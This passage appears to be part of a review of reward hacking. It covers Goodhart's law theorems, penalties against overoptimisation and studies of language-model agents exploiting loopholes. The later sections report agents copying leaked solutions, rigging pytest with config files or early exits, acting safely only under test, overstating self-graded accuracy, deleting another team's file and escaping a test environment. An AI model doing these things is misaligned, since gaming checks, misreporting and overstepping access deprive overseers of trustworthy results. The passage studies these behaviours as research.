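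Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a toy case in which each outcome is either good or bad. Suppose 1 percent of outcomes are good and each outcome independently has a 1/1,000 chance of being attainable. We get the same probabilities if every outcome has a random label from 1 to 1,000, the environment picks one label, and only outcomes with that label are attainable. The designer has to rank the outcomes before she knows which label the environment will pick, and the agent then brings about the highest-ranked outcome with that label.

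Her ranking is therefore a thousand separate lists, any of which might be the one that matters. Without information, the top outcome on a list is good 1 percent of the time. Raising this to 90 percent takes about 5.5 bits per list. The lists are unrelated, so information about one doesn't help with the others, and she needs at least 5,500 bits in all. The rarer attainable outcomes are, the more lists she has to fill.

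With an attainability of one in a million, the requirement in this toy case grows to 5.5 million bits, still less than a megabyte. Rare attainability therefore doesn't make a safe proxy impractical unless it also takes a great deal of information to pick out even one good outcome. Marklund and colleagues think it often does. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, they treat an outcome as the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one such record might take terabytes, and a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of them.

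The theorem needs independence in three places:

- The designer writes the proxy without information about the environment. If she knew the label in advance, she would have to fill only one list, at a cost of 5.5 bits.
- Whether outcomes are good is unrelated to whether they are attainable. If good outcomes were mostly the attainable ones, an agent could do well with a much poorer ranking.
- The reward for one outcome says nothing about the reward for another. Otherwise, what she learned for one list would help with the others.

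The version with groups of outcomes that share a reward relaxes the last of these, since only the rewards of different groups have to be independent. The relevant quantity is then a group's attainability, the highest probability with which the agent can bring about at least one of its outcomes. Suppose each group has 1,000 outcomes, and each outcome is attainable with probability 1/1,000. If their attainabilities are independent, at least one of them is attainable about 63 percent of the time, and the multiplier 1/p drops from 1,000 to 1.6. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the multiplier stays at 1,000.

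Marklund and colleagues expect similar outcomes to be attainable together, and conclude that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. Their conclusion is too pessimistic for parcels, but more convincing for goals like keeping a power grid safe. In their example, a coding agent earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold and protective equipment shuts down, so the agent loosens the thresholds, and then modifies the simulator to keep passing the tests. They concede that a designer can rule out any failure she has thought of, but argue that there are too many to think of.

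Limiting the agent's capability can make even a very poor proxy useful. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. They start from P₀, an even mixture of the best policies that one could choose in complete ignorance, and let the agent choose the mixture P that maximises

λ × (proxy return of P) − D(P ‖ P₀).

The last term penalises departures from the starting mixture, so λ measures optimisation pressure. If some of the starting policies are better than others, then for any limit on information, however tight, optimising some proxy within that limit at some λ above zero improves on the starting mixture.

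The proof uses a proxy that consists of a small fraction of the true reward plus a lot of random noise. Suppose two policies have true returns of 0 and 1, and the proxy is a tenth of the true reward plus noise. With no optimisation pressure (λ = 0), the agent picks the better policy half the time. A little pressure raises this to about 0.5 + 0.025λ, averaged over the noise, because the noise is equally likely to favour either policy while the true part always favours the better one. The proof covers only small λ, so experiments are needed to find how much further an agent can safely go.

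### Worst cases and ordinary ones

The three main theorems differ in what they require of the environment, and those that require more also reach more alarming conclusions.

| Result | Environment | Proxy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Any finite one, as long as the agent can make small changes to its policy in every direction | Ranks policies differently from the true reward | Some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward |
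| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Attributes share a limited resource, and omitted ones can fall very low | Omits something people value | Maximising the proxy ends arbitrarily badly |
| Marklund and colleagues | Unknown to the designer, with every outcome rarely attainable | Contains too little information about the true reward | Maximising the proxy falls below the safety threshold |

A proxy can also fail badly when the more demanding conditions don't hold. With the scanner that reads parcels repeatedly, a robot that maximises the proxy delivers nothing, even though the proxy rewards deliveries, the robot could deliver every parcel with certainty, and the designer may know the depot perfectly.

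A common reply is that results like these describe the worst case, and are weak evidence about the proxies people actually write or about agents that optimise only moderately. Cross and colleagues make part of this point about their own work. In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches, and its values match people's in three of the four possible settings. In the fourth, the trains crash, and the agent rates that setting highest. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and one such error is still enough to cause a crash. But this proves only that catastrophic proxies exist. Estimating how likely they are would require knowing which errors training tends to produce, and nobody has a good model of that.

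*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls the requirement of unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and proposes a definition based on ordinary behaviour. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes in a traffic simulation because the two correlate under ordinary driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. Under this definition, the negative of the true reward isn't a proxy, and an agent that is merely mediocre isn't reward hacking. The definition also suggests keeping the agent's behaviour close to the base policy as a remedy.

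Skalse and colleagues defend the stricter definition by arguing that nobody can predict which policies an agent will pass through in training. They mention an agent in a simulated running task that discovered a cartwheel so far beyond earlier performance that it broke the simulator. A guarantee that covers only ordinary behaviour would not have applied to that cartwheel.

The parcel robot shows what each definition misses. Suppose the base policy is to scan and deliver all four parcels, which takes 20 steps. Over those steps, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.875 with either scanner, because the policy never scans a parcel twice. With the scanner that reads each parcel once, the proxy is hackable by the strict definition, but optimising it does no harm. With the other scanner, optimising it reduces deliveries from four to zero, which is reward hacking by either standard.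 The designer could not have used the correlation to tell beforehand which depot was safe.

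## How far can a proxy be pushed before results get worse?

Suppose an answer's score is its true value plus random error, and the two are independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As with the exam candidates, the true value of a high-scoring answer is on average half its score. If a developer draws 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, its score averages about 4.6 and its true value about 2.3. Choosing by true value instead would give an average of 3.2. The error makes selection less effective, but drawing more answers still improves the chosen answer on average.

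When the score contains larger errors, less of a high score comes from true value. On average, that fraction equals the variance of the true value divided by the variance of the score. If the true value has a standard deviation of 1, raising the error's standard deviation from 1 to 3 lowers the fraction from a half to a tenth. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers then has an average true value of about 1, compared with 0 for an answer picked at random.

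Selection also makes a score look less useful than it is. In the first example, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all answers but only about 0.25 among the top-scoring 0.1%, although those answers are much better than the rest. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern benign because the true value keeps rising as the correlation disappears.

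Their analysis also covers error that depends on the true value. If the true value and the error jointly follow a bell curve, with variances a and b and covariance c, each extra point of score brings on average

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

extra points of true value. This rate is the same at every score, so selection either helps at every level or hurts at every level. A proxy that starts out useful never turns harmful, and a rise followed by a fall needs some other explanation.

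### When a few errors are enormous

One explanation is that the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for financial returns. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, a fairly high score is good evidence of quality, but an extremely high score nearly always comes from a huge error on an answer of ordinary quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of this for error that is independent of the true value. As the cut-off for the score rises, the average true value of the answers above it returns to the average for all answers.

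When the error is independent of the true value, selection can become useless but not harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call over-optimisation the weak form of Goodhart's law when it is useless and the strong form when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a harmful case in which the true value averages 1 and can't be negative, and very large errors occur mostly when the true value is close to zero. In one version, answers that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. Across versions of this case, the true value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the tail alone doesn't determine how much harm selection does.

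The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the base policy. It equals a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the probability of an answer under the new policy and q is its probability under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed.

Suppose an error larger than t has probability 1/t³ under the base policy. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers, and otherwise behaves as before, adds at least 1 to the average score at a KL divergence of only 0.013. A policy that produces errors above a million once in a million answers also adds at least 1, at a divergence of about 0.00003. A policy can therefore raise its average score by any amount with almost no penalty, while nearly all its answers stay the same.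 If the errors follow a bell curve instead, producing errors above 1,000 once in a thousand answers requires a divergence of about 500.

Gradually relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent, both are light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit.

The negative result shows that bad policies with a low penalty exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, because a policy may then raise its score by making rare errors more extreme and letting its other answers get worse. Capping the reward prevents this, but a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

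They also tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores on random strings of tokens, but it was unclear whether Starling's scores on random strings did. The researchers then searched for strings that Starling would score as highly as possible. A chatbot that used the best of these 1 percent of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. That is a very small gain for so much divergence, unlike the large gain at little divergence that the theorem describes.

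This is fairly good evidence that these two models have light tails, although there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, too many for any search to cover. It is weaker evidence that optimising against them is safe, because the positive result also requires the error to be independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example without independence, in which the true value follows a bell curve and scoring errors occur only for answers with a true value between −1 and 1. The errors have twice the spread of the true value, so extremely high scores come almost entirely from these ordinary answers. The average true value among the highest-scoring answers is therefore zero, even though the error is light-tailed.

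### When the path meets a wall

The true reward can also rise and then fall without any random error. In the two parcel depots, suppose the proxy reward is 1 per scan and 2 per delivery, while the true reward is 1 per delivery. The robot starts with an average of 3 scans and 1 delivery per shift, and training always changes its policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. In both depots, that means adding two deliveries for each extra scan.

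If the scanner reads each parcel only once, the robot has no parcels left to scan after 4 scans and 3 deliveries. It can still make deliveries, and it ends with 4 of each.

If the scanner reads parcels repeatedly, the robot instead runs out of time, at about 4.4 scans and 3.9 deliveries. From there it can earn more only by giving up deliveries, at four scans for each, and it ends with 20 scans and no deliveries. The proxy reward rises throughout, from 5 to 12.2 and then to 20. Deliveries rise from 1 to 3.9 and then fall to 0. (In the full set of visit counts the path would be somewhat different, but it would end at the same corners.)

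Karwowski and colleagues give this explanation for Markov decision processes in general. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees and the policy starts inside the polytope of attainable visit counts, training at first raises both returns. When the policy's path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow the face. The true return may fall from then on, or it may keep rising past several faces. With each turn, training gains less proxy reward per unit of distance, which makes a fall in true return more likely as optimisation continues.

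Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such falls are in grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, walks beside a cliff, branching trees, and environments with random transitions. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random. They used one as the true reward and blended the two to make ten proxies at increasing distance from it. They then optimised each proxy under increasing pressure.

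In 19.3 percent of the 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell. Falls were less likely when the angle between the proxy and true rewards was small, and less severe for agents that gave most weight to immediate reward. These falls are therefore not rare, but the 19.3 percent figure doesn't estimate how often they happen in practice, because designers don't choose their rewards at random.

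The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer believes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. She should stop when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector).

The left side shrinks as the angle between the path and the proxy grows. Once that angle exceeds 90° − θ, further training would lower some reward function within θ of the proxy, and the designer can't rule out that this function is the true one.

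In the depots, the proxy vector (1, 2) has a length of 2.24 and makes an angle of about 27 degrees with the true reward, so the threshold is 1. With the repeating scanner, the robot gains only 0.49 per unit of distance after the turn, so the rule stops it at 3.9 deliveries. With the other scanner, it gains 2 per unit after the turn, so the rule lets it continue to 4. If the designer had cautiously assumed an angle of up to 70 degrees, the threshold would be 2.1, and the rule would also stop the robot in the harmless depot, at 3 deliveries.

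In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Its guarantee also no longer holds if the true angle is larger than θ. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI should accept a principled limit on optimisation. However, the stopping rule lets a designer find a safe point if she has a bound on the angle. Their argument is stronger for large language models, because nobody has a reliable bound for them. But without a bound, it is also hard to decide where the limit should be.

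### Staying close to the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a quantity that a designer may find easier to estimate, the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. They prove that for any new policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Each gain is the improvement in that reward over the base policy, divided by the reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ (n − n₀)² / n₀, measures how much visit counts have changed. Here n₀ and n are the old and new counts, each scaled to sum to 1.

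The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it under the base policy. The remainder has a variance of 1 − r², so moving visit counts by χ² can raise its average by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward. Suppose r is 0.8, χ² is 1.5 and the proxy has risen by 1 standard deviation. The remainder can account for at most 0.73 of this, so the true reward has risen by at least 0.27 / 0.8, or about 0.33 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the remainder could account for the whole gain, so the proof no longer guarantees that the true reward has risen.

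This suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty on √χ². This penalty differs from the usual KL penalty on actions in two ways. One is that it discourages rare behaviour more strongly. If a policy raises the frequency of some behaviour from 1 percent to 10 percent, the KL divergence is 0.14 and χ² is 0.82. If the frequency rises to 10 percent from one in a million, the KL divergence is only about 1.1, but χ² is about 10,000. The heavy-tailed trick, which had a KL divergence of 0.013, has a χ² of about 1,000.

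The other difference is that the penalty applies to visit counts rather than actions. Small changes in action can add up over a long task. Suppose a robot walks 100 steps along a ledge, and its chance of slipping at each step rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. Each step hardly changes, but the robot's chance of falling rises from about 10 to 63 percent. Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation of diabetes patients, where a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time took blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They also proved that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because the whole answer counts as one action, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

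The researchers compared penalties in several settings:

- In the traffic simulation, where average speed stands in for short commutes, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, which speeds up the highway and strands everyone on the ramp.
- In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
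- In the glucose simulation, the true reward is the patient's health, while the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
- In the language-model setting, a small reward model is the proxy, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using each method's best penalty strength. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

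| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty gave very poor results in every setting. The visit-count penalty closed most of the gap to the best possible result in the traffic and glucose settings, but only a small part of it in the pandemic setting. In the language-model setting, where only the choice of divergence matters, the two penalties performed similarly.

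These figures somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because the researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which a designer can't see. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, but the guaranteed gain is never above zero.

The guarantee covers only policies that stay within what the base policy already does. In the parcel depots, a base policy that delivers all four parcels never scans a parcel twice. Any second scan would make χ² infinite, so the penalty prevents endless scanning even if the designer has never thought of it, but it would also prevent a new and better way of delivering.

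In practice, the protection is incomplete. Programs have to estimate visit counts with a second network, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the original method trained this network too little. Policies trained with that method still visited situations that the base policy never reached. Giving the network more training greatly reduced these visits.

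Liu and colleagues also sharpen the theory. They consider every reward function with the stated correlation and maximise the return under the worst of them. If P is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain is then at least

rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

In the example with r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 1.5, this guarantees 0.38 standard deviations instead of 0.33. The researchers' policies did better in the worst case than the original method's and about as well on the true reward. But the designer still has to supply r, and the researchers know of no principled way to choose it.

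### Measured curves for language models

The classic measurements of the rise and fall come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score (best-of-n).

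With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. The formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

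Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

A KL penalty during reinforcement learning did no better than stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. The language-model row of the table is consistent with this, because it compares the penalty with a run that went far past the peak. Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

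The 2022 paper attributes the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which answers are unlike any the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues suggest a compatible explanation, that the proxy's error probably depends on quality. They infer this because they had found light-tailed scores, which should not produce a fall if error is independent of quality. Answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes may tend to be bad in other ways.

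*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the answers. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall in quality therefore seems better established than either formula.

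None of this told developers how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose an answer. If M is the number of comparisons and K the limit on KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The reasoning resembles the calculation at the start of this section. In the model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve. A divergence of K is enough to pick the best of about eᴷ answers, which has a reward about √(2K) standard deviations above average. But M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. Once K reaches about log M, the data can't guide further optimisation. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

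To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0 percent, and it fitted slightly better when preferences were noisy. The experiments therefore strongly support slow growth with more data, but give weaker support for the exact form √log M. They used a gold model in place of human judges, and optimized with best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning. The law still needs testing with human judges and with policies trained in the usual way.

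In the model, scarce data limit how much a developer can gain from optimising a proxy, but results get worse only if the proxy rates some answers more highly than the data justify. Suppose a proxy scores each answer at its expected true reward given the comparisons, so answers the comparisons give no information about get an average score. As the developer optimises this proxy harder, results level off but never get worse.

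## What do current AI systems do when the environment rewards a loophole?

Many current language models exploit a loophole when the environment rewards it, and some look for one even when none exists. How often this happens depends on the model, whether it can access the answer or alter the tests, how hard the task is, and what it has seen other agents do.

### Small grids with a hidden score

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small puzzles from 2017, into text that a language model can read. Each puzzle has an observed reward, which the agent collects, and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. The two are the same in four of the puzzles and differ in the other five, which include:

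- Absent Supervisor, where the short path to the goal crosses a forbidden square. Crossing it always lowers the hidden score, but lowers the observed reward only if a supervisor is present.
- Tomato Watering, where the agent can water the plants or use a bucket that makes them all look watered.
- Boat Race, where the agent earns reward for entering arrow squares in the right direction. Like the CoastRunners boat, it can go round the track or keep collecting from one spot.

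They first tested four models without further training: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which ("Thinking") reasons at length before it acts. The prompt showed the grid and the possible actions but didn't state the goal. In Absent Supervisor, all four models took the forbidden path whether or not the supervisor was there, and their observed reward was 13 to 17 points above their hidden score.

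Some of the failures may come from confusion about the task. In Boat Race, the Thinking model completed laps without being told to and got a hidden score of 48, while the other Qwen model scored −9. Telling that second model to complete laps raised its score to 22, which closed just over half of the gap between the two, though Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the missing goal is not the main problem. Confusion can also make a model look safe. In a puzzle about accepting shutdown, the Thinking model scored well because it mistook the shutdown square for an item to collect.

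Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train smaller models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on the observed reward of four puzzles. In Boat Race, the models learned to step on and off a single arrow. The larger models' observed reward rose to about 22, while their hidden score ended near zero. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 on observed reward and 25 on the hidden score. That is better than any of the four untrained models, but the gap of about 15 points remained.

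Çağatan and Zhao attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. The models understand the grid well enough to find a way to earn reward almost immediately. Attempts that use it score higher than the others in their group, so training makes it more common before any attempt has tried the intended route. The researchers tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its own history and adding a bonus for randomness. None of these fixed the problem. The exploration prompt only delayed it, and a larger randomness bonus made the output incoherent.

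This can't be the whole explanation, because the observed reward gave the models little reason to prefer the intended route. The Thinking model's laps in Boat Race earned an observed reward of 24, only slightly more than the 22 earned from the single arrow. In Absent Supervisor, the detour earns less than the forbidden path whenever the supervisor is away, so a model that explored more would still have a reason to take the forbidden path.

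Lack of exploration better explains the failure in Island Navigation, where the observed and hidden scores are the same. The agent loses a point with each step, and entering the water ends the episode. The smaller models learned to head for the water because they lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering. In one training run, the largest model found the goal instead.

### How not answering came to pay

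Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes/no legal questions and rewarded it for sounding like a lawyer. The proxy reward counted case citations, legal jargon and total words. It did not depend on whether the model answered correctly, or answered at all. During training, the proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. The true score, which was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero.

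The true score stayed roughly flat even though the trained model had almost stopped answering. On 320 test questions, the untrained model got 50 percent right and about 40 percent wrong, and gave no usable answer to the rest, for an average true score of 0.10. The trained model got 7 percent right and 4 percent wrong, for an average of about 0.03. The averages are close because guessing at close to chance and not answering both score about zero.

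The proxy did not penalize abstaining, but this alone gives a model no reason to abstain, because a long text earns about the same reward with or without "Answer: Yes" at the end. Sahoo and Shenk prove that abstaining is optimal, but in their proof it is strictly better than answering only if texts with answers tend to be shorter. In practice, the length limit seems to have caused the abstentions. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), but the proxy rewarded added length up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed. The instructions asked for the answer at the end, so as the texts grew, the limit cut it off.

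Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing itself. Testing it with a larger limit would help settle this. They also trained only one model, once.

They suggest asking for the answer first, capping the length reward below the limit and adding a reward for correct answers. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on the proxy, compared with about 1.0 for a typical text late in training, so the reward for a correct answer would have to be more than about 2 points for a short one to score as well.

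### Answers within reach

In many coding tasks, the environment is a copy of a real software project, and someone has already written the solution. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei, trained models with 27 billion parameters on coding, terminal and office tasks. In one set of tasks, called CodeWorld, the model had to add a missing feature to a program, but finished versions of the code sometimes remained on the machine in build folders, archives or caches. During an early training run, the model took the solution from such sources in 12 percent of its CodeWorld attempts. These attempts made up 43 percent of those that earned a reward.

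The second figure is so much higher because honest attempts usually failed. In an initial screening with eight attempts per task, about 83 percent of the tasks had no successes. On such tasks, even a little copying can produce most of the successes that the model learns from. If one attempt in a group copies the solution and passes while the honest ones fail, training makes copying more likely and honest work less likely, just as rewarding a lucky guess can make honest abstentions less likely.

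To repair the environments, the team removed:

- version history that contained the fixes;
- files left over from building the software;
- installed copies of the project the model was working on;
- parallel folders with the same source code.

They also isolated the test files and restored them, so that a model couldn't raise its score by editing them.

A lenient grader caused a separate problem in the office tasks. One attempt got full reward although the system had rejected its commands as malformed 90 times in 144 turns. Soon afterwards, such errors appeared in every attempt and the reward collapsed. The team went back to an earlier version of the model and subtracted 0.1 for each malformed command, but performance degraded again. They then shortened the attempts, and performance collapsed a third time. Finally, they ended any attempt at its first malformed command and gave it zero reward,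 and training stayed stable for the next 100 steps. The team kept the earlier fixes each time, so we can't tell whether the last one would have been enough by itself.

Removing the answers from an environment prevents models from earning reward by copying them, but models may still look for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, including the Linux kernel. The environment had no network access, no later version history and no spare copies of the code. Nearly every model still searched for the solution in at least some tasks. They searched the project's history first, then the raw storage underneath it, and then the rest of the disk. One model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a whole project and rewind it to an earlier version, so the fix might still be there.

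Here too, more models tended to search for the answer on harder tasks, and none did when the task was to correct an email address or add a file-type label. Claude Opus 4.8 did not search for the answer in any task. Its only flagged action was inspecting the installed packages while fixing a build problem, which Gui accepts as ordinary engineering. Some of the other models' flagged actions, such as listing installed libraries, could also be innocent.

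Gui believes the models learned to search while training in environments that leaked answers. The *MACO-RL* figures show how this could happen, but Gui didn't train any models or see how their developers trained them. A model might also search because its training text describes how programmers recover lost code.

Blocking access works only while agents cannot get past the barrier. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

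### Tests the agent can alter

An agent that can't find the answer may still be able to make the tests report success. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) graded code with pytest, a common tool that runs the submitted code and loads configuration files supplied with it. This allows at least three tricks. The code can quit early and report success, it can return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, or it can include a configuration file that reports failures as passes. They also wrote a stricter grader that blocks all three tricks by calling the program from outside and comparing its output as text.

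Four open models were trained on 1,461 hard programming problems, with pytest as the only source of reward. When the prompt described ways to cheat the tests, all four models learned to use them. Their pytest pass rate rose, while their pass rate under a stricter grader stayed near zero. Forbidding the tricks in the prompt delayed and reduced their use but didn't prevent it. In a second version, the prompt didn't mention cheating, and the models knew about the tricks only from documents in earlier training. All four still learned to cheat, although one did so later and less often than the others. Some models also cheated the stricter grader by writing the expected outputs into their programs.

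*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested four other loopholes. Models learned to:

- behave safely only in situations that looked like tests;
- overstate how often their answers were correct when they graded themselves;
- copy text to raise an automatic score;
- change a score field that the environment had left exposed.

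In some cases, ordinary performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common, so a developer who watched only ordinary performance could easily miss the problem.

The shortcuts transferred beyond the original task in "structured but limited ways". They spread to models that imitated a model using them, and in several cases they lasted longer when learned through reinforcement than through imitation. Fixing an environment may therefore not remove the shortcuts from a model already trained in it, and a model can pick them up without ever training in a faulty environment. Whether training on loopholes leads to wider misbehaviour is a separate question.

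### The example of other agents

Hu and colleagues then used two of their trained models as bad examples, one that mostly used the configuration-file trick and one that mostly quit early. The researchers showed other models up to ten passing submissions from these two, all from other tasks, and asked the other models to write their own code. The table gives the percentage of new submissions in which a model cheated after seeing ten examples.

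| Model | Configuration-file examples | Early-exit examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The configuration file probably spread more easily because it looks like a normal part of a test setup, whereas a command to quit has no obvious place in a solution. Capability alone doesn't explain the differences between models. A weak model may be unable to recognize or reproduce the trick, but GPT-5.5 could presumably have recognized and reproduced it.

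The researchers also passed work down a chain, in which each agent saw only submissions from the one before. Cheating tended to die out across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks it sometimes persisted or grew after the original cheat had left. A simplified version of their analysis shows why. Suppose each agent sees k passing submissions, of which a small fraction x cheat. Its chance of seeing a cheat is about kx. Let θ be the probability that it cheats after seeing one, and u the probability that an agent that has seen none solves the task. Among the next round of passing submissions, the fraction that cheat is then about

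(kθ / u) × x.

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, cheating falls by almost half at each step if agents solve 90 percent of tasks honestly, but doubles if they solve only 25 percent. Honest solutions dilute the bad examples, and hard tasks produce few honest solutions.

Those bad examples came from models that researchers had deliberately trained in a faulty environment. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating can also start without such training. In 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, teammates shared a record of their submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. The rate was 94 percent among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

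Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The record seems to matter partly because agents can learn from it how to cheat, and a rejection doesn't remove that information. After seeing an accepted cheat on an earlier problem, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents whose earlier record had also been empty.

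In both sets of experiments, the agents copied without further training. An agent's environment includes other agents' work, so a team can fill an initially clean environment with loopholes by itself.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three things that count as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using.

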